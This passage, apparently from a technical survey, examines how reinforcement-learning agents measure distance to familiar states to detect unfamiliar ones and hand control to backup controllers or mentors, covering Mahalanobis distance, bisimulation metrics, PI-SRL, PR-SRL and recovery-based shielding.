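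Mahalanobis distance suits data that form a roughly elliptical cloud around the mean, but a pendulum that always swings equally far produces a ring of positions and velocities. If the ring has radius 1, every logged state has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.41. A pendulum hanging still is at the centre of the ring, so its distance is zero, even though the log contains no such state.

Distance to the mean treats the mean as the only representative. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) instead fits several Gaussian clusters to the encoded states of a robot policy and takes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one. Each cluster is then a representative with its own shape, and the distance can work for states that lie on a ring if there are enough clusters along it.

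Estimating the covariance matrix also takes a lot of data. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) computes Mahalanobis distance on vectors of 1,056 numbers that encode camera images and the robot's pose. The covariance matrix of these vectors has about 558,000 distinct entries, and it has no inverse if it is estimated from fewer than 1,057 samples. A common remedy is to add a small constant to each diagonal entry. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) does this and also tries Tanimoto distance, which compares a vector's direction and length with those of the mean. Tanimoto distance ignores correlations, but for vectors of this length it takes on the order of a thousand operations per state, compared with a million for Mahalanobis distance.

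*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated landing task with eight state variables. It introduced nine kinds of fault, such as sensor noise and a stuck engine, and compared each detector's scores after the fault with its scores at the same time steps of normal runs. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a faulty moment higher than a normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

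Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.649. Kernel density estimation, which sums kernel values around stored states and is the most similar of the eight to nearest-representative distance, averaged 0.730. A model that predicts the next state, with its prediction error used as the score, did best at 0.874.

The averages hide large differences between faults. When the fault shifted the observed states to a new range, kernel density reached 0.997 and Mahalanobis distance 0.981. When the agent received its observations a few steps late, no detector did better than 0.697. A delayed observation can look normal on its own, so a distance between single states gives little sign of the delay.

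### Images and many variables

Straight-line distance becomes less informative as the number of variables grows. Take points whose $m$ coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each coordinate adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance between two points, so a typical distance is about $\sqrt{m/6}$. The standard deviation of the distance stays near 0.24 however large $m$ is. With 1,000 random representatives, the typical distances from a new state are roughly:

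| Variables | Nearest representative | Farthest representative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 | 1.0 | About 65 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 40.1 | 41.5 | 1.04 |

If a state has 10,000 independent variables, the nearest representative state is hardly closer than the others. The effect is weaker for real states because their variables depend on each other, and the number that vary independently determines how strong it is.

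Irrelevant variables cause problems much sooner. The example car from the start was 0.10 from the valley-floor representative and 0.27 from the left-slope one, so the squared distances differ by 0.064. Suppose the state also includes the brightness of the sky, which varies at random between 0 and 1. This adds an amount to each squared distance that averages 0.17 but varies widely, so this one variable often makes the left-slope representative the nearest.

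In an image, most of the variables may be of this kind. A colour image of 60 by 80 pixels has 14,400 numbers. If a black obstacle of 5 by 5 pixels turns white, 75 of the numbers change by 1, which is a distance of 8.7. If the whole image gets brighter by 0.1, the distance is 12. A slight change in lighting can therefore produce a larger distance than a complete change in the obstacle's colour.

A larger test fits this account. In Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, fifteen detectors face four kinds of fault in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The AUROC of the two detectors that use only the position of the current state was:

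| Environment | Variables | Kernel density | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 0.696 | 0.645 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 0.816 | 0.753 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.769 | 0.890 |
| Ant | 27 | 0.652 | 0.916 |
| Humanoid | 45 | 0.666 | 0.959 |
| Breakout | 128 | 0.693 | 0.797 |

Kernel density did better than Mahalanobis distance with up to eight variables and worse with 17 or more. The number of variables may not be the only reason, since the environments differ in other ways and kernel density also depends on the kernel's width. The best detector, which again scores transitions instead of single states, averaged 0.958.

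For Breakout, a video game, Mittag and colleagues compressed about 1,600 black-or-white pixel values to 128 numbers with a fixed random projection. This gave them continuous variables and a covariance matrix they could estimate from the available runs. But a random projection roughly preserves the distances between images, so irrelevant pixels still affect the distance.

### Learned representations

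A neural network can learn which differences matter. The agent then measures distance between the network's internal vectors instead of between raw states.

Proto-RL, from Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations*, learns the vectors and the representative states together:

1. An encoder turns three consecutive images into a vector of 128 numbers and scales it to length 1.
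2. The agent compares the vector with 512 learned prototypes and converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. A slowly changing copy of the encoder does the same for the next observation, with the constraint that every prototype gets an equal share of the observations in each batch.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the prototypes so that the first set of probabilities predicts the second.

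Observations that follow one another therefore tend to be near the same prototypes. The equal shares keep the encoder from assigning everything to one prototype, but they also require each prototype to account for about 0.2% of a batch, so a rarer state will usually have to share a prototype. The probabilities in step 2 hide distance in the same way as normalised kernel weights, so a warning would have to use the similarities themselves.

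Yarats and colleagues use the prototypes for exploration and for learning new tasks, not as a warning. Training the encoder without rewards would help with warnings, because the encoder is less likely to discard details that do not affect the current task. But all distances change while the encoder is learning, so a threshold set earlier may no longer be right.

*Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation* (Corneil, Gerstner and Brea, 2018) introduces VaST, which turns each image into a string of bits. In the paper's 3D mazes, the agent saw exactly the same image again only 0.05% to 0.3% of the time, but many images share a code, so the agent can count transitions between codes and plan with a table. If it has never tried an action at some code, it averages the values from the codes with the smallest *Hamming distance*, the number of bits that differ.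 For example, 10110 and 10011 are 2 apart.

In one test, an invisible wall blocked one arm of a T-shaped maze during training. Corneil and colleagues then moved the agent through that arm and into the familiar part of the maze. The first images got new codes, and the later ones got the codes of states at similar positions. So a new code correctly indicated unfamiliarity here.

The encoder does not guarantee this, because it gives every image a code, and the code of a strange image may already be in the table. Hamming distance also counts every bit equally, whatever it stands for. As in Proto-RL, distances change during training. If VaST later assigns an image to a different code, it deletes the old transitions from the table and adds new ones.

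### Bisimulation: similar rewards and similar futures

A *bisimulation metric* ignores what states look like and treats them as close if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar futures. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the definition as

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big[\,|r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot|s,a),\, P(\cdot|t,a)\big)\Big].$$

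Here $P(\cdot|s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next states. $W_d$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one set of probabilities into the other. Without randomness, it is $d(s',t')$, the distance between the two next states $s'$ and $t'$. Because $d$ appears in its own definition, the agent solves for it like the Bellman equation, with repeated sweeps that start from zero.

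The toy problem with states 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 shows how this works:

- States 0.7 and 0.9 both earn 1 and move to 0.9, so their distance is 0.
- States 0.3 and 0.7 differ by 1 in reward and then move to 0.7 and 0.9, which are equivalent. Their distance is 1.
- States 0.1 and 0.3 earn the same reward and then move to 0.3 and 0.7. Their distance is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

These equal the differences in value (10 − 10, 10 − 9 and 9 − 8.1). The straight-line distance is 0.2 for both the first and last pairs.

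In general, the distance is an upper limit on the difference in value. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, prove this by following both computations round by round. Values and distances all start at zero, so the limit holds at first. If it holds after $n$ rounds, then without randomness

$$
\begin{aligned}
|V_{n+1}(s) - V_{n+1}(t)| &\le \max_a \big[\,|r(s,a)-r(t,a)| + \gamma\,|V_n(s')-V_n(t')|\,\big]\\
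&\le \max_a \big[\,|r(s,a)-r(t,a)| + \gamma\, d_n(s',t')\,\big] = d_{n+1}(s,t),
\end{aligned}
$$

so it also holds after the next round. The value function therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 under this distance, even where it jumps as a function of position and speed.

Ferns and colleagues also use the metric to build neighbourhoods by picking seed states and grouping each with the states within a radius $\varepsilon$. The value of a group differs from the true value of any of its states by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. On a 25-cell grid, a tighter version of this bound rose and fell with the actual error, though it became looser as $\gamma$ increased.

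To compute the distance exactly, the agent has to compare every pair of states, which takes on the order of $|S|^4\log|S|$ operations per action and round for $|S|$ states. Ferns and colleagues tested a simpler metric that was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ it switched abruptly from grouping no states to grouping all of them. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) extends the definition to continuous states, where listing every pair is impossible.

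A more basic problem with using the distance as a warning signal is that the formula needs the new state's rewards and transitions, which the agent does not know if the state is unfamiliar. In practice, a network has to estimate the distance using data from other states. Even a perfect estimate would measure compression error rather than how little the agent knows about the state, because a state it has never visited is at distance zero from any familiar state that behaves the same way.

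Methods that learn the distance usually replace the maximum over actions with an average over the current policy's actions. The resulting distance limits how much that policy's value can differ between two states, but it can collapse to zero. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, prove that when movements are deterministic, the average distance is proportional to the average difference in reward. A mountain car that never reaches the flag receives a reward of −1 at every step, so the distance between any two of its states is zero. This is correct for the failing policy, whose value is −100 in every state, but it removes the information the agent needs to find a better policy.

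The distances can also grow without limit if the network's predictions of future vectors keep moving farther apart. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong saw this in Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), an earlier method, on a pole-balancing task with rare rewards. They capped the length of the vectors, rewarded the agent for reaching states it predicted badly, and trained the vectors so that the action leading from one state to the next could be predicted from them.

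On the pole task with irrelevant noise variables added, their combined method succeeded where both DBC and a standard method without bisimulation failed. On a noisy mountain car task, no method without the extra reward made progress. These experiments tested how well the methods learn a task, and Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding seemingly irrelevant information could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations.

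Later work has changed the distance itself. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the policy-based version can assign distance zero to states that should differ, and attributes this to the way it compares rewards. Averaging rewards over actions can cause the problem. For example, if pushing left earns 1 in one state, pushing right earns 1 in another, and the opposite push earns 0 in each, a policy that picks either at random earns an average of ½ in both.

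*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) uses predicted rewards instead of actual ones to keep distances from collapsing to zero when rewards are rare. But its proof relies on random errors in the predictions, and distances that come from such errors do not necessarily reflect differences in value.

*PAMD* (2026) also points out that a flexible distance function can learn to match the target while the encoder beneath it learns little, and therefore restricts the function's form.

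### Counting the steps between states

Distance can also be the number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. Two positions on either side of a thin wall may be 10 centimetres apart but 40 steps from each other.

Step counts also limit values. Suppose a car can reach a representative state with a value of −63.4 in 5 steps. The car's current state then has a value of at least −65.2, since the car could drive to the representative first and continue from there. If the car can also get from the representative to its current state in 5 steps, the current state's value is at most −61.5, by the same argument in reverse.

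The step count between two states needs to be measured in both directions, and often a path exists in only one. A car at a cliff edge may be one step from the bottom, but it can't get back up, so the two states can have hugely different values even though the step count down is small. An agent that uses step counts as a warning should take the larger of the two.

The agent also has to estimate the step counts. A log records how many steps a policy took between two states, which may be far more than necessary if the policy took an indirect route. Continuous states almost never recur exactly, so "reaching" a representative state has to mean coming within some radius of it, and a second distance is needed to measure that radius. The estimate is least reliable for new states, which have no recorded routes and are where the warning matters most.

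### Unfamiliar states that look familiar

With a learned distance, the encoder may give an unfamiliar state the same vector as a familiar one. The distance between them is then zero, so the unfamiliar state goes undetected. Adding more representatives does not fix this.

A predicted vector can resemble the training data even when the prediction is badly wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an example in a world model, a network that predicts future vectors from past images and actions. When the model was used to predict what would happen as a simulated car drove into a failure region missing from its training data, the predicted car jumped to a safe place.

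They then trained a world model on 1,000 safe drives that never entered the failure region. Using different signals of unfamiliarity, they built several safety monitors and checked each against the true dynamics:

| Signal | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the state vector | 99% | 56% | 0.77 |
| Density of the state vector and action together | 98% | 87% | 0.92 |
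| Disagreement between several prediction networks | 93% | 95% | 0.94 |

The first two signals are densities, but a distance between the same state vectors would have the same problem. Including the action helps because an unfamiliar action in a familiar state can still indicate an error.

Adding the action to the distance calculation is less reliable with raw states. In the test with six environments, Mittag and colleagues also computed Mahalanobis distance on states and actions together. This raised the average AUROC from 0.827 to 0.862, but most of the gain came from Acrobot, where AUROC rose from 0.645 to 0.871. On LunarLander, it fell from 0.753 to 0.683.

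Research on image classifiers suggests why representations lose this information. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a classifier is trained on one kind of image, such as X-rays, and compresses its input as far as the task allows, it discards whatever marks an image as an X-ray. That information is the same for every training image, so it doesn't help tell the classes apart. In practice the compression is only partial, but a detector built on a network trained on medical images still had a 53% false-positive rate for handwritten digits at a 95% true-positive rate.

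*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes an especially severe collapse in classifiers trained on a single kind of image. It builds on an earlier finding that classifiers map images of the same class to almost the same point, so the centres of $C$ classes span only $C-1$ dimensions. A policy network that chooses among three actions might similarly keep little beyond what separates those actions. The space Vamshi and Yang use to pick their examples groups states by action, so it would be a risky basis for an alarm for the same reason.

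*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) measures distance in a representation learned from the physical observations rather than in the policy's action features. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* instead uses the policy's own encoder. This shows what the policy itself responds to, but a difference that the encoder has discarded cannot trigger a warning.

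Using a network trained on many kinds of images solves only part of the problem. Yang and colleagues used such a network without fine-tuning and measured the distance to the nearest training images. The false-positive rate was 0.9% for foreign kinds of images but 79.7% for new classes of the familiar kind. With a network fine-tuned on the task, the rates were 38.9% and 61.8%, respectively. They therefore first use distance in the general network to reject foreign images, then distance in the task-trained network to find new classes. An agent could keep two sets of representative states in the same way, but Yang and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it is unclear how much this would help in reinforcement learning.

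## Handing control to a backup controller in unfamiliar states

An agent can use the distance to its nearest representative state to decide when to give up control. It acts on what it has learned when it is near a representative, and hands over to a *backup controller* when it is far from all of them. The backup controller is a trusted policy that does the task safely but not very well, such as a hand-written program that keeps a helicopter in the air but lets it drift.

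*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) presents PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), a method for tasks in which crashes during training are damaging. The agent first learns to copy a backup controller and then tries to improve on it, handing control to the backup in unfamiliar states.

### A risk of 0 or 1

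Each representative stores a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and a value $V(s_i)$. In a new state $s$, the agent finds the nearest representative and copies its action, whereas KBRL and its compressed versions average over transitions or representatives. The state $s$ counts as known if this representative is within a threshold distance $\theta$, and as unknown otherwise. García and Fernández define the risk of a state as

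$$\varrho(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \min_i d(s,s_i)<\theta,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This formula has no term for harm. Geibel and Wysotzki had earlier defined risk as the probability that the agent's policy ends in an *error state*, in which the attempt ends with damage. An agent has to crash many times to estimate that probability. It can compute a distance without crashing, but the distance measures risk only under García and Fernández's assumption that all error states are unknown.

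### Copying the backup controller

The agent starts without any representatives and repeats three steps:

1. Measure the distance from the current state to the nearest representative.
2. If it is below $\theta$, take the action stored there.
3. Otherwise, let the backup controller act, and store the state and the backup's action as a new representative.

The backup controller makes every decision at first, then fewer as the memory fills up. In a car-parking task, the agent was making almost all decisions itself after 40 to 50 attempts, and the car never hit anything during this phase.

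García and Fernández tried a seemingly simpler method with a simulated helicopter, letting the backup do the whole task and storing every state it passed through. After 100 attempts of 6,000 steps each, the agent had 600,000 stored states, but it still crashed continually when it flew by copying the action stored with the nearest one. A copied action is never quite what the backup would have done, and the small differences push the helicopter into states that the backup never visited, where the nearest stored action fits even less well.

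The three-step procedure stops this drift. When the helicopter is more than $\theta$ from every representative, the backup corrects its course and the agent stores the correction, so the memory fills with the states that an imperfect copy reaches. With this procedure, fewer than 50,000 representatives were enough to fly without crashing.

### Improving on the backup

The agent first runs the copied policy for a number of attempts and gives each representative a value, the average discounted reward that followed its first use in an attempt. It then explores by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the stored actions. If it reaches an unknown state, the backup controller takes over until the agent is in a known state again.

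The agent learns only from attempts with a total reward close to the best so far, so a crash normally leaves the memory unchanged. For each known state in a good attempt, it compares the stored value with what happened:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

If $\delta$ is positive, the noisy action replaces the stored one and the stored value rises by $\delta$ times the learning rate. Suppose the stored value is 10, the reward is 1, the next state's value is 11 and $\gamma = 0.9$. Then $\delta = 0.9$, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the new value is 10.09. If $\delta$ is negative, nothing changes. Unknown states visited during a good attempt become new representatives, stored with the backup's actions.

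The agent ignores outcomes that are worse than expected, so if a lucky gust of wind makes a poor action look good, later bad results do not correct the value. García and Fernández describe this update as risk-seeking, which is odd in a method meant for safety. Learning only from good attempts reduces the problem but does not remove it.

In the parking task, the backup controller took a long route around an obstacle. After 50 attempts, the agent had found a shorter route on the same side, closer to the obstacle. After 100, its memory also contained a route around the other side. After 200, only the route around the other side, which was shorter, remained in memory.

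### Choosing the settings

García and Fernández set $\theta$ to the average distance that the backup controller covers in one step. Suppose it moves through the states (0, 0), (0.03, 0.04), (0.09, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.16). The three steps have lengths 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, so

$$\theta = \frac{0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05}{3} \approx 0.067.$$

On this route, the agent would store the first and third states. The second and fourth are each only 0.05 from a stored state, so they count as known.

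This rule is easy to apply and doesn't require any crashes, but it measures how fast the system moves rather than how far a stored action can be trusted. If the same controller acted twice as often, the system would move about half as far per step and $\theta$ would halve, even though the task would be no more dangerous.

The maximum number of representatives, $\eta$, comes from running the backup several times and measuring how much the runs differ:

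$$\eta = n + \sum_i \left\lfloor \frac{\max_j d(s_{0i}, s_{ji})}{\theta} \right\rfloor .$$

Here $n$ is the number of states in the first run, $s_{0i}$ is its $i$-th state, and $s_{ji}$ is the $i$-th state of run $j$. The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the first run has four states, $\theta$ is 0.1, and the largest deviations from those states are 0.02, 0.08, 0.25 and 0.32. The rounded terms are 0 + 0 + 2 + 3 = 5, and adding the first run's four states lets the agent keep nine representatives. The formula assumes the runs spread out along a line. If they spread in many directions, covering them takes far more representatives.

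When the memory is full, the agent deletes the representatives it has used least often. García and Fernández considered more careful rules, such as deleting the states that contribute least to the overall approximation, but rejected them because they take too much computation.

The noise level $\sigma$ controls how much risk the agent takes. At $\sigma = 0$ it tries nothing new, while larger values take it farther from known states. García and Fernández suggest starting at $9 \times 10^{-7}$ and increasing $\sigma$ until the policy is good enough or there is too much damage, so the user may not learn which values are too risky until the damage has occurred.

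### Four experiments

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks. The rewards in the table are averages per attempt before any exploration.

| Task | State variables | $\theta$ | Maximum representatives | Backup's reward | Copy's reward | Storing every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 3 | 0.01 | 207 | 4.75 | Almost the same | Similar |
| Pole balancing | 4 | 0.02 | 12,572 | 9,292 | 9,230 | 8,055, mostly failed |
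| Helicopter hovering | 12 | 0.3 | 49,735 | −78,036 | −85,130 | Kept crashing |
| Business simulator | 12 | 100 | 513 | €5.24 million | €4.02 million | €3.98 million |

Choosing which states to store made a clear difference only for the pole and the helicopter, which need constant correction. The thresholds are hard to compare across tasks because García and Fernández do not explain how they scaled the variables. The car moves half a metre per step, so its threshold of 0.01 cannot be in metres.

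*Car parking* requires steering a car at constant speed around an obstacle and into a garage, with random noise in the steering. With $\sigma = 0.0009$, the car had no collisions in 500 attempts, but the policy was only slightly better than the backup. With $\sigma = 0.09$, the average reward rose to 6.1, but there were about 79 collisions. Increasing $\sigma$ by a further factor of ten led to more collisions and less reward.

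*Pole balancing* here uses a single pole and attempts of up to 10,000 steps. An attempt fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. At the best noise level, 126 of the 243 failures came in the first third of training. The agent receives the most reward when the pole is upright and the cart is centred, so better policies also kept the agent farther from failure. But in the parking task, the shorter routes ran closer to the obstacle.

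In *helicopter hovering*, the agent sets four continuous controls in changing wind. At a medium noise level of 0.0009, it never crashed in 5,000 attempts, and its average reward was about −36,000, a loss less than half the backup's. At 0.009, the average reward improved to about −15,100, but the agent crashed a few times.

In the *business simulator*, the agent makes ten decisions per step, such as setting prices and advertising budgets, while competing with five programmed companies. Each attempt lasts 52 steps unless the agent's company goes bankrupt. Low and medium noise caused no bankruptcies, but the highest reward came at a noise level that caused a few.

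García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with two other methods, which also started from the backup's behaviour. One of them, which evolves a population of neural networks, had won a helicopter-control competition in 2009. In the helicopter task, it earned slightly more reward than PI-SRL, about −14,300 per attempt, but crashed far more often, always early in training. In the other three tasks, PI-SRL achieved a higher total reward with fewer failures.

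The other method, by Geibel and Wysotzki, maximises $\xi V(s) - \rho(s)$, where $\rho(s)$ is the learned probability of ending in an error state and $\xi$ sets how much weight reward gets against that risk. The agent needed about 3,000 attempts to learn this probability for the helicopter and 6,000 for the pole. In the business simulator, it never learned the probability because it saw too few bankruptcies. PI-SRL could compute distance from the start, which is the best argument for using it.

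But the experiments do not show how much of the safety came from the distance rule. None removed the handover while keeping the small noise and selective learning, and none compared different thresholds on the same task.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

PI-SRL assumes that known states contain no failures. But if a representative is 0.004 from a wall and $\theta$ is 0.01, its neighbourhood reaches 0.006 beyond the wall, so a car can drift into the wall without entering an unknown state. García and Fernández acknowledge that exploration will often lead the agent into failures if known states border directly on error states. Even with exploration turned off ($\sigma = 0$), the car collided repeatedly when they tripled the steering noise after the copying phase.

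The backup must also be able to recover from any state where it takes over. A car approaching a cliff at 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 10 metres to stop. If the distance to representative states first exceeds $\theta$ when the car is 6 metres from the edge, the car goes over even if the backup brakes immediately. A backup that always drives at 5 metres per second needs only 2.5 metres to stop, so its safe record is little evidence that it could recover in this situation.

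The method also requires that nearby states need similar actions. Suppose a two-legged robot lands on its left foot first if it tilts slightly left and on its right foot first if it tilts slightly right, and has to push off with whichever foot is on the ground. If the agent has stored a tilt of +0.004 with the action "push with the right leg", a tilt of −0.004 is only 0.008 away and counts as known with $\theta = 0.01$. The robot therefore pushes with its right leg while that foot is still in the air. The backup controller would have chosen correctly, but the agent does not hand over control, and small random changes to the action are unlikely to turn a right push into a left one.

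Deleting rarely used representatives can cause a similar problem. A state from which the helicopter recovers after a violent gust may come up once in a thousand attempts, so its representative is among the first deleted. García and Fernández accept that the agent can forget such rare states. If no other representative is within $\theta$, the state becomes unknown again and the backup handles the next gust. But if a representative of an ordinary state lies just within $\theta$, the agent copies its action without calling the backup. If someone later runs the learned policy without the backup, the recovery is no longer available at all.

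These errors matter more than unnecessary handovers, which usually cost only some reward.

### A risk that rises gradually

García and Fernández later addressed the problem of late handovers. In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2019), they argue that a helicopter may already be beyond rescue when it enters an unknown state. Their new method, PR-SRL (Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning), therefore makes a handover more likely as the distance grows. At each step, the backup acts with probability

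$$\varrho(s) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-k\,\dfrac{d-\theta}{\theta} - 1\right)},$$

where $d$ is the nearest-representative distance and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. (The printed equation has a sign that would shift the curve to the right. The formula here shifts it to the left, as their description and results require.)

| Distance | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=6$ | $k=12$ | PI-SRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
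| 0 | 50% | 12% | 0.7% | 0.002% | 0% |
| $0.5\,\theta$ | 62% | 38% | 12% | 0.7% | 0% |
| $\theta$ | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 100% |
| $1.5\,\theta$ | 82% | 92% | 98% | 99.9% | 100% |

With $k = 6$, the backup has a 72% chance of acting at least once if the agent spends ten steps at half the threshold distance. With $k = 1$, the backup acts half the time even at a stored state, which leaves the agent little room to improve.

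PR-SRL also skips the copying phase and starts with an empty memory. In a separate test on the helicopter, PI-SRL reached a similar reward with a similar number of failures whether it started this way or with the copying phase, so the copying phase is unnecessary if the goal is only to improve on the backup.

The gradual curve reduced failures. The researchers ran each version ten times, for 5,000 attempts with the helicopter and 100 in the business simulator. There were no crashes or bankruptcies with $k$ at 1, 3 or 6, and at $k = 6$ the reward was about as high as PI-SRL's. Failures reappeared at $k = 12$, where the curve is close to PI-SRL's sudden switch.

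Even with no bankruptcies in 1,000 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The researchers also used these same two tasks to identify $k = 6$ as a good value. They recommend starting at $k = 1$ and increasing it gradually, which is a safer way to tune than increasing the noise alone.

With $k = 12$ and no shift, the helicopter agent explored in unknown states on 122 of the 6,000 steps in an average attempt. Shifting the curve to the left reduced this to 47, but increased the number of handovers in known states from 483 to 739.

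PI-SRL was in unknown states for 667 steps per attempt, or 11% of the time. Few attempts ended in a crash, so most of these states were harmless, at least with the backup in control.

The gradual curve gives the backup more time, but risk still depends only on distance, so a representative right next to a wall gets the same low risk as one in open space. PR-SRL also depends on the quality of the backup. With a backup that crashed occasionally, the agent still learned a near-optimal policy and crashed less often than PI-SRL did, but it no longer avoided crashes completely. The final policy was much worse when the backup crashed constantly.

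### When asking for help is provably safe

Later theoretical work examines when a distance rule can guarantee safety. Here the backup controller is a mentor, such as a human driver, who shows the agent what to do when asked. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume that an action the mentor chose in one state is almost as safe in a nearby state as the mentor's own choice there. Using it lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between the states. This is less strict than assuming that nearby states need similar actions, because two different actions may both be safe.

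Even so, they prove that distance alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the states between 0 and 1 into many sections. In each section, either of two actions may be the safe one, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking there.

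With 10,000 sections, a million steps and $L = 1$, a wrong action has at most a 0.005% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the agent asks for help in only 1,000 sections, it has to guess in the other 9,000 and will be wrong in about half of them. These risks add up, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe over all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

The guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent then asks the mentor at random times, to find out which policies in the class agree with the mentor, and also whenever its proposed action is unfamiliar. To judge whether an action is unfamiliar, the agent measures the distance from its current state only to earlier states where the mentor took that action. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, the mentor once braked in a state 0.02 away, and the nearest state in which the mentor accelerated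 is 0.30 away. The agent may brake without asking, but it must ask before accelerating.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward and are never reset. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and acts alone. Entering a situation that the mentor would have avoided therefore counts against the agent, even if the mentor then takes over. As the run gets longer, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will outperform its mentor, whereas PI-SRL is designed to outperform its backup controller.

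The threshold for $T$ steps and $n$ state variables is $T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Unlike PI-SRL's, it gets smaller the longer the agent operates, because a longer run has more chances for a rare mistake. The number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps require about 100,000 questions with two variables and about 590,000 with the helicopter's twelve, so the mentor would be flying the helicopter more than half the time.

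The 2025 guarantee also requires that the mentor's actions in nearby states lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. If movement is deterministic, a mentor who switches from pushing left to pushing right at some border violates this assumption, because the two pushes lead to different states. The agent must also measure distances perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

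An agent's confidence is not a reliable substitute for distance. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far right during training. In the test, the coin was elsewhere, and the agent could ask an expert for help when it was unsure which action to take. Asking for help improved its results, but it rarely asked when it came across the misplaced coin, and usually did so only after it had reached the right-hand wall and found nothing there.

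### Checking whether the backup can still recover

Other recent methods hand control to the backup when it would otherwise lose its chance to recover, instead of when the state is unfamiliar. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) present a method that predicts, before each action, what would happen if the learner acted for one step and the backup then took over for a fixed number of steps. The learner may act only if the system would very probably stay within its safety limits and reach a region where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup acts immediately.

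If the car is approaching the cliff at 10 metres per second, this test triggers the handover before the car is within 10 metres of the edge, regardless of how many representative states are nearby. At 5 metres per second, the car can get much closer to the edge before the handover.

Distance still matters in this method because it affects how uncertain the predictions are. Goodall and Belardinelli predict movements with a *Gaussian process*, a model that uses similar past transitions to estimate the next state and the uncertainty of that estimate. With a single noise-free observation and a Gaussian kernel of width $\ell$, the variance of a prediction at distance $d$ from it is $1-\exp(-d^2/\ell^2)$ times the maximum, which gives 22% of the maximum at half a kernel width, 63% at one width and 98% at two. In open space, even a very uncertain prediction may stay within the safety limits, so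 the learner can continue, but a little uncertainty is enough to trigger a handover close to a wall.

The total risk is at most the sum of the risks allowed at each step. To keep the chance of a failure over 1,000 steps to at most 1%, the method can allow a 0.001% risk per step. Goodall and Belardinelli report no safety violations in their simulated control tasks, and higher rewards than the safe-learning methods they compared it with. The guarantee depends on a well-calibrated model of the movements, and the user must supply a backup controller and a region that the controller provably never leaves.

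*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related approach that starts from a small region already proved safe. It then adds every state from which the backup controller can return to that region within a set time without breaking a safety limit. *SAFTER* (2026) builds on the same idea, but adjusts the learner's action instead of replacing it, and trains the learner with this adjustment in place.

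*RECREG* (2026) removes the need for a ready-made backup by training one alongside the task policy. The backup only has to be good enough from the starting states, not the safest possible. But a weaker backup can recover from fewer states, so it takes over more often than necessary.

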